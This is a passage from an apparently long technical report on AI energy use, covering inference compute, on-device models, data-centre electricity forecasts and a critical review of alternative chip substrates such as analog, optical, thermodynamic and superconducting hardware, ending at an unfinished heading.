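With *p* = 0.2, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 89 per cent. Repeated sampling works best where a computer can check the answers, as with software tests or formal proofs. It helps less when attempts tend to fail for the same reason. Ten attempts use about ten times the energy of one, so hardware that is ten times as efficient could make ten attempts with the energy that one used before.

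Extra inference can also take the place of a larger training run. Suppose a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs ten attempts at a problem, each taking 10<sup>14</sup> operations, while a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> solves it in one. If the larger training run increases parameters and data equally, the larger model has about 3.2 times as many parameters and needs 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per answer. The extra training then pays for itself after

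(10<sup>27</sup> − 10<sup>26</sup>) ÷ (10 × 10<sup>14</sup> − 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> requests

Below 1.3 trillion requests, the smaller model needs fewer operations overall. Chips that made inference ten times cheaper but left the cost of training unchanged would raise the break-even point to 13 trillion. Efficient inference chips could therefore lead developers to train smaller models and run them for longer on hard problems. These models would be more capable than the size of their training runs suggests, and laws that count only training operations would not account for the difference.

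Longer reasoning also increases the share of compute used for inference. If reasoning made each chatbot reply take a hundred times as many operations, 10 billion replies, rather than a trillion, would use as much compute as a frontier training run. Ten billion replies is about ten for each of ChatGPT's weekly users.

Estimates of inference's current share of AI electricity use differ. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate was about a third. Litowitz and colleagues put it at 60 to 70 per cent in 2024, up from roughly a third in 2023, and cite a projection of about two-thirds for 2026. A jump that large in one year, followed by two years of no growth, probably reflects different counting methods more than a real change. Forecasts should be tested with inference at both a third and two-thirds of the total.

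### Models on personal devices

Some inference could move out of data centres. Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token, on hardware from Apple, Nvidia, AMD and SambaNova. They used about a million queries, half of them real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest reasoning questions. For chat, another AI model judged whether each answer was at least as good as one from the much larger Qwen3-235B. For the other queries, the researchers compared the answers with known solutions.

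The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, handled 71 per cent of the queries, compared with 23 per cent for the best local model of 2023. Picking the best local model for each query raised the figure to 88.7 per cent. This is an upper limit, because it assumes perfect knowledge of which model will succeed. It may also be too high, because the paper gives 88.3 per cent for one large set of reasoning questions in its main results but 63 per cent in an appendix. Its simulation of a mixed local and cloud system uses an overall figure of 80.7 per cent.

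The paper's main measure, accuracy divided by average power, rose by a factor of 5.3 from 2023 to 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. Accuracy per joule rose by a factor of 18 in 16 months. Models again contributed a factor of 3.1, but hardware contributed 5.9 because newer chips also finish sooner. Hardware improving at 40 per cent a year would have gained only a factor of 1.6 in 16 months, so the comparison probably mixes chips of different ages and types. For the power-based measure, the graphics card that represents 2023 has a datasheet from 2019.

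Accuracy per joule is more useful than accuracy per watt for forecasting energy use, because the latter doesn't account for how long a machine takes. The table shows results for the small Qwen3-4B model in a four-bit format.

| Device | Power | Time per query | Energy per query | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 9.5 W | 36.8 s | 350 J | 38.0% |
| Apple Mac with M4 Max chip | 240 W | 3.5 s | 840 J | 44.5% |
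| Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 220 W | 2.5 s | 550 J | 44.5% |

The phone has 7.2 times the Mac's accuracy per watt but only about twice its accuracy per joule. In a test of agents on computer tasks, the Mac scored 3.7 times higher per watt than a server with eight H100s but used 2.9 times as much energy per task.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80 million queries, with small models on Macs answering some and Qwen3-235B on an H200 answering the rest. If the system routed 80 per cent of queries correctly, it used 64 per cent less energy than sending every query to the large model. They attribute the saving mainly to the smaller models, not to more efficient hardware.

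A data centre could save even more energy by running the same small models itself. With batches of 64, a B200 achieved 28 to 31 times the Mac's accuracy per joule. Multiplying the B200's energy by 2.44 to cover the rest of a data centre still leaves it 11 to 13 times ahead. However, the Mac's power readings may be too high. The published results imply that its GPU drew about 350 watts with the Qwen3 models, but the lowest power rating the paper gives for its main machines is 145 watts, which appears to be the Mac's. Using 145 watts would reduce the B200's lead to roughly 5 to 11 times.

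Local models therefore seem unlikely to save energy compared with small models in a well-used data centre. They could still relieve a shortage of data-centre power, and they work offline and keep data private. At present they are fairly severely limited. GPT-OSS-120B needs far more memory than most people's computers have, the phone was slow and less accurate, and about 95 per cent of the hardest reasoning questions remained unsolved. The study also tested mainly single questions and included only 245 agent tasks. If local use does grow, part of AI's electricity consumption will move from data centres to homes and offices, and forecasts of data-centre demand would not include it.

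### Electricity demand to 2030

The IEA projects that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3 per cent of world demand. It would grow by about 14 per cent a year, compared with 17 per cent in 2025. The slowdown is sharper for AI-focused data centres, whose electricity use grew by 50 per cent in 2025 and is projected to triple by 2030, or grow by about 25 per cent a year.

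Forecasts for the United States vary more. Mytton compares the IEA's forecast of 426 TWh for 2030 with EPRI's 2026 scenarios, which range from 383 to 793 TWh. Consumption in 2024 was roughly 180 TWh. He doubts the highest figures because companies have a strong financial incentive to improve efficiency.

The amount of computing that a tripling of electricity use would support depends on how fast efficiency improves, and the IEA's summary gives no annual rate for its projection. If operations per joule improve by 40 per cent a year, AI-focused data centres could do about 16 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2025. If energy per task kept falling tenfold a year, they could complete 300,000 times as many tasks of the present kind. Demand for that many seems unlikely, so either the fall will slow or tasks that need much more computing will use most of the gain. The IEA counts efficiency among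 the main trends that determine demand, so its projection presumably includes some improvement already. Subtracting a better chip's full energy saving from the projection would therefore count part of that improvement twice.

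## Alternative substrates and the evidence for each

An alternative substrate could in principle beat the limits of conventional silicon by using physical processes for part of the calculation. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) proposes specialised chips that work this way. In an idealised digital circuit, a logic gate's output depends only on its present inputs, signals travel in one direction, the same inputs always give the same result, and a central clock keeps everything in step. Real components don't naturally behave like this, and making them do so takes energy. A physics-based chip gives up some of these properties, so a multiplication that takes tens to hundreds of transistors in a digital chip might need only a handful of components.

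Several of the proposal's authors work for Normal Computing, a start-up that develops such chips, but they acknowledge that a new chip usually takes over only some steps of an algorithm. By the partial-gain formula given earlier, a chip that takes over the steps that use 90 per cent of the energy cuts total energy use by at most a factor of ten.

### Analog computing in memory

An analog memory array stores each parameter as the conductance of a cell, which measures how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows, and each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance. The currents in each column add up on a shared wire, so the array multiplies and adds without reading any parameters from memory. For example, inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts across cells of 3 and 5 microsiemens in the same column give 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 microamps.

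The rest of the system is digital, so the array needs a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) for each input and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) for each output. An array of *N* by *N* cells performs *N*<sup>2</sup> multiply-adds with *N* conversions of each kind, so the converters add

*N*(*E*<sub>DAC</sub> + *E*<sub>ADC</sub>) ÷ *N*<sup>2</sup> = (*E*<sub>DAC</sub> + *E*<sub>ADC</sub>) ÷ *N*

to the energy of each multiply-add. If the two conversions take 2 picojoules together and *N* is 256, this is about 8 femtojoules. The table shows how the figure changes with array size and precision. It assumes that each extra bit of precision quadruples the conversion energy, which is roughly true for an ADC limited by thermal noise.

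| Array | 2 pJ per pair of conversions | One more bit (8 pJ) | Two more bits (32 pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 31 fJ | 125 fJ | 500 fJ |
| 256 × 256 | 8 fJ | 31 fJ | 125 fJ |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 2 fJ | 8 fJ | 31 fJ |

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is rated at 93 femtojoules per FP4 operation, or 186 per multiply-add, including its memory and control circuits. A small analog array with precise converters would use more energy than that on conversion alone. Larger arrays spread the conversion energy over more operations, but they lose voltage along their long wires, and layers that don't fill the array waste part of the saving.

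*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio et al., 2023) reports measurements from a complete IBM analog chip with 35 million memory cells, which performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. That is slightly higher than Blackwell Ultra's FP4 peak of 10.7 trillion, even though the IBM chip used an older 14-nanometre process. The largest model tested, which transcribed speech, had about 45 million parameters spread over five chips. At that density, a 70-billion-parameter model would need nearly 8,000 chips. Using fewer chips and reloading their arrays with new parameters would bring back the data movement that the design avoids.

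In *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, Leroux and colleagues (2025) simulated a design in which analog arrays store a conversation's keys and values and calculate with them in place. They estimate that it would cut the energy of the attention step by a factor of up to 10,000 compared with GPUs, with text quality similar to that of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The design avoids reading the keys and values from memory, which takes energy that batching can't reduce. But in the earlier example of 32 users with long conversations, removing those reads entirely would reduce the energy per token only by a factor of 10, from 1.9 joules to 0.19. Each conversation would also need enough analog cells to store about 21 billion numbers.

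Another difficulty is that analog hardware makes errors, some random and others persistent because a particular cell always holds slightly the wrong value. Persistent errors matter for diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many steps and can repeat the same error at each one. *ASSERT* (2026) reduces the damage by adjusting how much randomness the model uses at different steps. It also cites an earlier design, AIG-CIM, that improved throughput and energy efficiency more than a hundredfold over Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020.

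Physicists at Sandia National Laboratories are more optimistic about the long run. They argue in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that a digital multiply-add involves thousands of switching events, and that an analog cell with two transistors and a capacitor could replace them with a few transfers of charge. Their target is 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, which they say is 100 to 10,000 times less than present systems use. That comparison assumes present systems use 10 to 100 picojoules. The H100 is rated at 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, so the target would be a 7- to 700-fold improvement on that chip. Blackwell Ultra in FP4 is already just inside the target range.

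### Optical computing

Optical processors encode numbers in the brightness or phase of light. A modulator multiplies by dimming or shifting a beam in proportion to a parameter, and a detector adds up the light from several beams. Light loses little energy as it travels, so the design avoids charging wires inside the multiplier. It needs lasers, modulators and the same converters as an analog memory array. It also needs electronic memory, because light is hard to store.

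Lightmatter, which also develops optical links, published measurements of a complete optical processor in *Nature* in 2025. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes six chips in one package that ran image classifiers, a BERT language model and a program that plays Atari games, with accuracy close to that of ordinary electronics. The processor performed 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format while drawing 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light:

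65.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s ÷ 79.6 W ≈ 0.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J

This is about 60 per cent of the H100's rated efficiency. The experiment is strong evidence that optical processors can run real neural networks accurately, but it doesn't show an energy saving.

Larger optical arrays would share the converters among more multiplications, as in the analog case. However, optical components can't be much smaller than the wavelength of the light, around a micrometre, while transistors are about 50 nanometres apart, so a large optical array takes up a lot of chip area. Optical processors may be better suited to tasks where speed matters most, since light crosses the array in a fraction of a nanosecond.

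### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips are modeled on features of the brain. Their artificial neurons store parameters in nearby memory and send short signals, called spikes, only when they have information to pass on. A neuron that receives no spike does almost no work. This avoids operations on zeros and reads from distant memory, but the chip has to deliver each spike to the right neurons, and many designs need several time steps to represent one number.

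If a tenth of the neurons in a network spike in each time step, a calculation that takes one step needs a tenth of the work, but the saving disappears if it takes ten steps. Serving many users also weakens the advantage. With 32 unrelated requests in a batch, the chance that none of them uses a given neuron is 0.9<sup>32</sup>, or about 3 per cent, so the chip still has to read nearly all the parameters.

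In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2. In preliminary results, the model, which avoids most matrix multiplication, had up to three times the throughput of transformer models on a small GPU for portable devices, with half the energy. The comparison changes both the model and the chip, so the chip may account for only part of the improvement.

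Most neuromorphic chips use ordinary digital transistors. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* points out that such chips can't exceed the physical limits of CMOS, and that their energy savings depend on how much work they can skip on a given task. They suit sensors and other devices that respond to occasional events. For training large models, where almost every part of the network is active, the paper still favours GPUs and TPUs because they have higher throughput and better software.

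### Thermodynamic and probabilistic chips

Thermodynamic chips calculate with the random thermal noise that digital chips use energy to overcome. Designers arrange a circuit so that its random fluctuations favour states that represent good answers. Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* describes some circuits that must settle into equilibrium before the answer can be read, and others that finish on a fixed schedule, which can be faster.

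Early hardware has been small. Normal Computing built a circuit board with eight coupled oscillating circuits whose fluctuations give the inverse of a matrix. Natural noise was too weak to drive them, so the company added artificial noise, which used energy. Its later chip, CN101, does the processing digitally. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) presents the chip as part of a British research programme. Quanta reports that outside experts had not yet assessed CN101.

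Stephen Whitelam of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has simulated larger circuits. Molecular Foundry (2026) reports that a simulated network he and Corneel Casert trained recognised 93 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test on which a basic linear classifier scores about 92 per cent. In *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025), Whitelam simulated a circuit that turns noise into images of digits. By his rough comparison, it would give off about 100 billion times less heat than a digital neural network doing the same job. That figure comes from simulated physics, and a working device would also need circuits to program it and read the result. The paper discusses an analog hardware version only as a hypothetical, although Live Science's *'Thermodynamic computer' can mimic AI neural networks* says that scientists "have built" such a computer.

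Probabilistic bits, or p-bits, are a related approach that is easier to build. A p-bit flips at random between two values, and its neighbours influence how often it takes each one. UCSB's *p-computers Keep Winning* reports that p-bit algorithms beat a leading quantum annealer, a machine for optimisation problems, on a standard problem from the physics of magnets. Generating images or text is a different kind of task, and the oscillator-based image generator that Shepherd describes is closer to it. The baseline for that generator is methods based on Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model.

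### The claim of a 10,000-fold saving

The start-up Extropic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have proposed a p-bit computer that could match GPUs on a simple image task with about one ten-thousandth of the energy. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. News sites reported on it in July 2026, including IO+ in *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient*.

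The task is to generate images like those in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, after reducing every pixel to black or white. The proposed chip works as follows:

1. It starts with random bits in place of an image.
2. A grid of 70 by 70 p-bits takes these as input. Of its 4,900 p-bits, 834 represent the image and its label, and the others help to capture patterns. Most of them connect to 12 others.
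3. Each p-bit repeatedly takes a new random value. If the weighted sum of its inputs is *z*, it becomes 1 with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), which is 50 per cent for *z* = 0 and 88 per cent for *z* = 2.
4. After about 250 rounds, the grid passes a slightly cleaner image to the next grid. The deepest version has eight such stages.

Splitting the task into stages solves a problem with earlier p-bit designs. A single network that represents all the images well tends to get stuck producing one kind, such as shoes, and takes a very long time to reach another. Each stage has a simpler job, so it settles quickly.

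The energy per image is the number of stages times the rounds per stage, the p-bits per grid and the energy of updating one p-bit. With the rounded figure of 2 femtojoules per update, this is

8 × 250 × 4,900 × 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> J ≈ 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> J

The paper's more detailed estimate is 1.6 nanojoules per stage, or about 13 nanojoules for eight stages. A 10,000-fold saving would imply that a GPU needs about 130 microjoules per image, which is close to the paper's figure of roughly 100 microjoules for simulating the same p-bits on a GPU.

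The GPU figures, and therefore the proposed chip's advantage, depend heavily on the image quality chosen for the comparison. The paper lists three versions of a variational autoencoder, a small neural network that produces an image in one pass. Their calculated energy use rises from 23 to 1,700 microjoules as the images improve, which is about 1,800 to 130,000 times the chip's.

The GPU is Nvidia's A100 from 2020, and the calculation uses its 32-bit rate of 19.5 trillion FLOP/s at 400 watts, or only 4.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/J. Peak efficiency is 29 times higher on the H100 at 16-bit precision and about 220 times higher on Blackwell Ultra at FP4. If the small networks used these chips equally well and kept their quality at lower precision, the advantage would fall from 10,000 times to about 350 and 45 times, respectively. These corrections may go too far, because the networks would probably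 not reach the peak rates. Even on the A100, the measured energy was 1.5 to 4 times the calculated figure.

Extropic built and tested only the circuit that produces random bits, which uses about 350 attojoules (0.35 femtojoules) per bit. That is roughly a quarter of the estimated energy of updating a p-bit. The rest of that estimate comes from models of the circuits that combine the inputs, distribute the clock signal and carry values between neighbours. The images came from a GPU simulation of the complete computer.

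Jelinčič and colleagues write that their model almost certainly underestimates the energy a finished device would use. They expect such simplified estimates to be within a factor of two or three for individual circuits, and generally within an order of magnitude for complete designs. They also argue that communicating with other chips would take little energy, because each grid runs for many rounds before it sends a result.

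**More complex images.** In the same paper, the team combined p-bits with a conventional neural network to generate images like those in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The conventional network translates between colour images and the bits that the p-bits can handle. It could be about ten times smaller than a purely conventional network of the same quality, so the whole system would use roughly a tenth of the energy. Nearly all the remaining energy goes to the conventional part, so even p-bits that used no energy would save little more.

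### What the claim implies for language models

The 10,000-fold figure is weak evidence about large language models, because the paper didn't test one. Text is also a poor fit for this hardware. A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands of possibilities, and in a typical layer every value depends on thousands of others, while each p-bit depends on about 12 neighbours. Jelinčič and colleagues found that adding p-bits without adding connections could make results worse, and they consider it naive to expect an easily wired connection pattern to suit any kind of data.

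Size is another obstacle. The team estimates that a million p-bits would fit on a 6 by 6 millimetre chip. Each p-bit has 12 connections, and two p-bits share each connection, so the chip would hold about 6 million parameters at one parameter per connection. A 70-billion-parameter model would need nearly 12,000 of these chips, and their combined area would be more than 500 times that of Taalas's large hard-wired chip. A newer manufacturing process would shrink the p-bits. The chip could also load different parameters in turn, but the energy estimate assumes that it rarely does so.

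Extropic has since designed transformer-like models, which are closer to language models, for its Z1 chip. *Z1T* (2026) estimates that they would be more than 100 times as energy-efficient on Z1 as on an H100. The models use 4-bit parameters, and each output connects to only four inputs. Z1 averages many random results to get ordinary numbers, and conventional programmable chips called FPGAs do the operations that p-bits can't. Extropic calls the study preliminary and has released the parameters of one of its larger models, so outsiders can check the quality of that model's output.

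A hundredfold advantage would still be remarkable, but the figure is an estimate. The most informative comparison would be with the best conventional model of equal quality, running on a current GPU with a full batch. A layer with four inputs per output does far fewer operations than one with thousands, and a GPU could get some of the resulting energy saving by running a smaller model. Until someone measures a complete system this way, forecasters have no good reason to assume any particular saving for large language models.

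### Critics and replies

Normal Computing's *AI inference needs new hardware* objects that p-bits require users to train new models, when users want to run the same models and tools on different hardware. Normal is a competitor, but the objection is fair, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can't simply move it to a sparse grid of p-bits.

Extropic replies that present models suit GPUs because researchers developed them on GPUs, and that different hardware might have led the field to different, more efficient models. Aifer and colleagues make the same argument for physics-based chips in general. The argument is plausible, since transformers succeeded partly because GPUs run them well. But GPUs were already cheap and widely available when researchers began to use them for neural networks, whereas researchers would have to take up p-bit computers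 while they are still rare.

Whitelam told Quanta that existing thermodynamic designs are only as capable as small neural networks from around 1990. He thinks larger circuits and more training could improve them, as happened with digital networks, but that this "remains to be seen". Quanta also noted that Extropic's work had not been peer reviewed. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* reports that the work has since been published in the journal *npj Unconventional Computing*. Although it has now been peer reviewed, its energy figure still comes from simulation rather than measurement.

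Combining p-bits with GPUs is a possible compromise. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) describes a system in which a neural network on a GPU estimates how to clean up an image and a probabilistic computer does the random sampling. This design keeps the conventional network and its energy use, so the partial-gain limit applies. Extropic's founder, Guillaume Verdon, expects gains of about 100 times for niche uses and up to 10,000 times in specific cases, according to *Thermodynamic computing becomes cool* in Communications of the ACM. In July 2026, Extropic announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million (Extropic, 2026).

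### Reversible logic

A conventional circuit charges a wire to represent a 1 and then dissipates the energy as heat. Reversible, or adiabatic, logic returns much of that energy to the power supply for reuse. It also loses no information, so Landauer's bound doesn't apply.

The saving comes from changing voltages slowly. If a wire with resistance *R* and capacitance *C* charges gradually over a time *T* much longer than *RC*, the energy lost is about

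*E* = (*RC* ÷ *T*) × *CV*<sup>2</sup>

compared with ½*CV*<sup>2</sup> for a sudden change. With *T* = 20*RC* the loss is a tenth of the conventional figure, and with *T* = 200*RC* it is a hundredth. But a circuit that runs ten times more slowly needs ten times as many copies to do the same work in the same time. Leakage limits the gain as well. The circuits also need extra logic to preserve information that a conventional chip would discard.

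Vaire Computing has tested this approach on a chip called Ice River. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the power supply that recovers the energy is on the chip. This matters because an inefficient supply could easily lose whatever energy the logic saves. The approach dates back to the 1960s, and Michael Frank worked on test systems at MIT in the 1990s.

*IEEE Spectrum* reported around the start of 2025 that the long-term gain might reach 4,000 times, which is a theoretical projection. By the formula above, that would require *T* = 8,000*RC*. If *RC* is a picosecond, each voltage change would take 8 nanoseconds, compared with about half a nanosecond for a full cycle on a present-day GPU. The chip would use less electricity but run at least 16 times slower, so matching the GPU's speed would require much more silicon. No one appears to have run a useful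 neural network on reversible hardware yet.

### Superconducting logic

Superconductors carry current without resistance when they are cold enough. Superconducting logic replaces transistors with Josephson junctions, which are two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. The junctions switch very quickly with very little energy, and superconducting wires carry signals with almost no loss.

The chips usually run at about 4 kelvins, and removing their heat takes far more energy than producing it. For a room at 300 kelvins, even an ideal refrigerator needs

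(300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 watts

of power for every watt it removes. Real coolers need several times more. The table assumes 300 watts, which is reasonable for a large helium plant but optimistic for a small cooler. It compares the energy per switch with the 4.8 × 10<sup>−17</sup> joules estimated earlier for the H100.

| Type of junction circuit | Energy per switch | Advantage before cooling | With ideal cooling | With 300 W per watt |
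|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary switching | 2 × 10<sup>−19</sup> J | 240 times | 3.2 times | 0.8 times |
| Slow, energy-saving switching | 1.4 × 10<sup>−21</sup> J | 34,000 times | 460 times | 110 times |

With ordinary switching, the energy used in cooling cancels the whole advantage. The lower figure comes from Yokohama National University, where Ayala and colleagues used circuits that save energy much as reversible logic does. In 2020 they demonstrated a 4-bit microprocessor with about 20,000 junctions, which is far too small for a modern neural network. The university estimated that such circuits could be 80 times as efficient as conventional ones after accounting for the energy used in cooling.

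Memory is probably the hardest problem for superconducting computing. Superconducting memory takes up much more space per bit than DRAM, so a large model would have to keep its parameters in conventional memory. That memory can run at 77 kelvins, where ideal cooling takes only 2.9 watts per watt of heat removed, but it still uses energy for every read. Each wire from a warmer part of the system also carries heat into the colder part.

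Researchers at imec have modelled how a complete system might handle these problems. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems*, by Kundu and colleagues, predicts large speed gains for both training and inference of language models. In a 2024 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, imec's researchers described a shoebox-sized stack of boards that would perform 20 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision while drawing 500 kilowatts. That is 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J, about 29 times the H100's rated efficiency. This figure is a projection for hardware that nobody has built, and conventional chips would narrow the gap while it was being developed.

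Researchers are still working on individual devices, including a layered one that MIT Physics describes in *A tiny superconducting sandwich could help computers use less energy* (2026). Better devices are useful only if manufacturers can make millions of them on a chip and supply them with data.

### The six substrates compared

The table lists the largest AI task in the work described above. "Measured" means that physical hardware ran the task.

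| Substrate | Main energy saving | Main added cost | Largest task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog in memory | Reading parameters and multiplying | Converters, correcting errors | Speech model with 45 million parameters | Measured, inference |
| Optical | Charging wires in multipliers | Lasers, modulators, converters | Image classifiers and a BERT model | Measured, inference, no saving over an H100 |
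| Neuromorphic | Skipped operations, local memory | Delivering spikes, extra time steps | Language model with 370 million parameters | Preliminary results, inference |
| Thermodynamic or probabilistic | Random sampling | Repeated rounds, conventional helper chips | Small images, and transformer-like models | Simulated or estimated, inference |
| Reversible | Energy recovered from wires | Slower operation, more circuits | No neural network | Test chip |
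| Superconducting | Switching and wires | Cooling, conventional memory | Large language models | Modelled, training and inference |

Training is harder than inference for most of these substrates. Analog memory cells respond unevenly to the small changes that training makes, and their persistent errors can accumulate over a long run, as rounding errors do in four-bit training. Extropic trained its image models by simulating p-bits on GPUs, and the superconducting result for training comes from a model of a system that hasn't been built. For now, forecasters have little reason to include a gain from any of the six substrates in their estimates of frontier training compute. For inference, early gains are most likely in small models and specialised tasks, and analog memory has the best measurements to support it.

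## Choosing between more silicon and a new substrate

No alternative substrate has yet saved energy on a large language model in a measured test, so anyone who backs one is relying on future progress. How much progress is enough depends on who is deciding. A developer needs equipment for data centres that open in the next few years and can buy only what is on sale. A funder, such as a government agency or an investor, can wait ten years and accept that most projects fail. A forecaster must judge when a new substrate might arrive and how much difference it would make. All three should compare a new substrate with the silicon that will exist when it arrives.

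### The advantage needed to draw level

If silicon's efficiency improves by a fraction *g* each year and a new substrate takes *T* years to reach volume production, the substrate must be (1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup> times as efficient as today's silicon just to match silicon by then.

| Years to volume production | Silicon improves 40% a year | 29% a year | 13% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 times | 3.6 times | 1.8 times |
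| 8 | 15 times | 7.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 10 | 29 times | 13 times | 3.4 times |

Silicon improving at 40 per cent a year would overtake a tenfold advantage in less than seven years. The slower rates are those given earlier for GPUs at a fixed number format and for TSMC's latest manufacturing step. They may be more realistic, because shortening number formats further would bring little more gain. The calculation also assumes that the new design does not improve while silicon does. A team that keeps improving its design can start with a smaller advantage.

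The substrate will usually run only part of the workload, and the rest will stay on conventional chips, which keep improving. This doesn't move the break-even point, but it shrinks the benefit beyond it. The next table applies the partial-gain formula to a substrate that starts 100 times ahead while silicon improves by 40 per cent a year. The last two columns show how the overall gain depends on the share of today's energy use that the substrate can take over.

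| Years to volume production | Advantage left | Overall gain, 90% share | Overall gain, 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 times | 6.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 8 | 6.8 times | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 3.5 times | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |

A claimed hundredfold efficiency gain can therefore shrink to a factor of two or three even if the claim is accurate. If the chip can't train models, it affects an even smaller share of a developer's total energy use. Even an inference chip that used no energy would improve overall efficiency by a factor of only 1.5 if inference accounts for a third of the total, or 3 if it accounts for two-thirds.

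### Other costs of switching

A substrate that uses standard CMOS can be made in existing factories, but it competes with GPUs for capacity there. One that needs new materials also needs new production lines, and its early yield, the share of chips that work, is likely to be low. In a simple model, the yield is *e*<sup>−*AD*</sup>, where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. A chip of 8 square centimetres has a yield of 45 per cent at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, but only 2 per cent at 0.5. Smaller chips and spare circuits raise the yield. According to Chen and colleagues, noise and drift in analog memory arrays remain largely unresolved at large scale.

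Buyers with plenty of power won't pay much extra for efficiency alone. Five years of electricity costs only about 12 per cent of an H100's price, so a chip of the same speed that used no electricity would be worth only about 12 per cent more to them, leaving aside savings on buildings and cooling.

Software takes years to mature even for ordinary accelerators. Chen and colleagues report that AI systems in real use often run at only 5 to 20 per cent of their capacity, and that new chips often arrive before programmers have finished tuning software for the previous ones. For a new substrate, Aifer and colleagues want engineers to keep writing in familiar tools such as PyTorch while a compiler decides which steps go to which chip. Moving data between chips can also cancel the gain from a new substrate. Aifer and colleagues describe an optimisation chip that was over 1,000 times faster than CPU-based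 solvers on a problem with 1,440 variables. They note that such prototypes often lose this speed-up on larger problems because loading and reading the data takes too long.

Accuracy losses reduce a noisy chip's energy advantage over a GPU. If the chip needs three attempts to match one on the GPU, the advantage falls by a factor of three. Training the model in simulation first doesn't always help, because real devices differ from the simulated ones.

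The models may also change before the chip ships. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that chips take years to design, so engineers have to guess what models will look like two to five years ahead. A team that started designing a chip for LSTMs in 2016 would have finished it just as transformers were replacing LSTMs.

### Three earlier attempts

IBM spent nearly 20 years on a computer made of Josephson junctions, the superconducting switches described in the previous section. In 1966, an IBM researcher showed that a junction could switch in less than a nanosecond (Mody, 2016, *Between research and development*). By the early 1980s, the programme had about 125 staff and cost $20 million a year.

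In 1980 an IBM committee compared Josephson chips with the silicon it expected over the following 15 years. It estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that gave off the same heat. It also found that manufacturers had shrunk silicon circuits further than anyone had hoped, without overheating them. A task force then voted 12 to 3 to cancel the Josephson programme, but IBM gave it two more years under a manager who concentrated on production. A second study found the technology less certain to work and less competitive with silicon than before, because making the junctions reliable would slow the circuits and the memory cells seemed harder to shrink. IBM cancelled the programme on 23 September 1983. A Japanese government programme that ran until 1989 reached the same conclusion.

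*Josephson computer technology* (Hayakawa, 1986) reports that individual Josephson switches could operate in under 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). But a switch stayed on until its current stopped, and the power supply had to take more than 600 picoseconds to change direction for all the switches to reset reliably. IBM said it stopped mainly because it had trouble designing a fast cache memory and because semiconductors were improving rapidly. At today's rate of improvement, 40 per cent a year, an advantage of three to six times would last only about three to five years.

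Google's TPU succeeded under very different conditions. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the first version was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of its day, with 30 to 80 times as many operations per second per watt. Part of the advantage came from using 8-bit numbers, while the GPU used 32-bit ones. The TPU was an ordinary digital chip, and Google took only 15 months to design, build and install it. At 40 per cent a year, silicon would have improved by a factor of about 1.5 in that time. Google was also its own customer and controlled the software.

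The first TPU could run models but not train them, so Google continued to train them on GPUs. Its designers had planned for LSTMs and older kinds of network, and the transformer appeared in the same month that they presented their results. Transformers also consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so later TPUs could run and train them. Specialising in an operation that many models share proved much safer than specialising in one model.

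Lightmatter, which makes the optical processor described earlier, shifted its emphasis from computing to the links between processors. According to TechInsights' *Lightmatter Connects Chiplets Optically*, the company found while working on computing that these links were limiting further gains, so it developed an optical layer to connect processors. But it hasn't abandoned optical computing. MIT News described the processor and the links as its first two products in 2024, and Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* still lists both, with the links first. A new technology may therefore reach data centres as a component of conventional systems before it does any of their arithmetic.

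### A thousandfold gain by 2035

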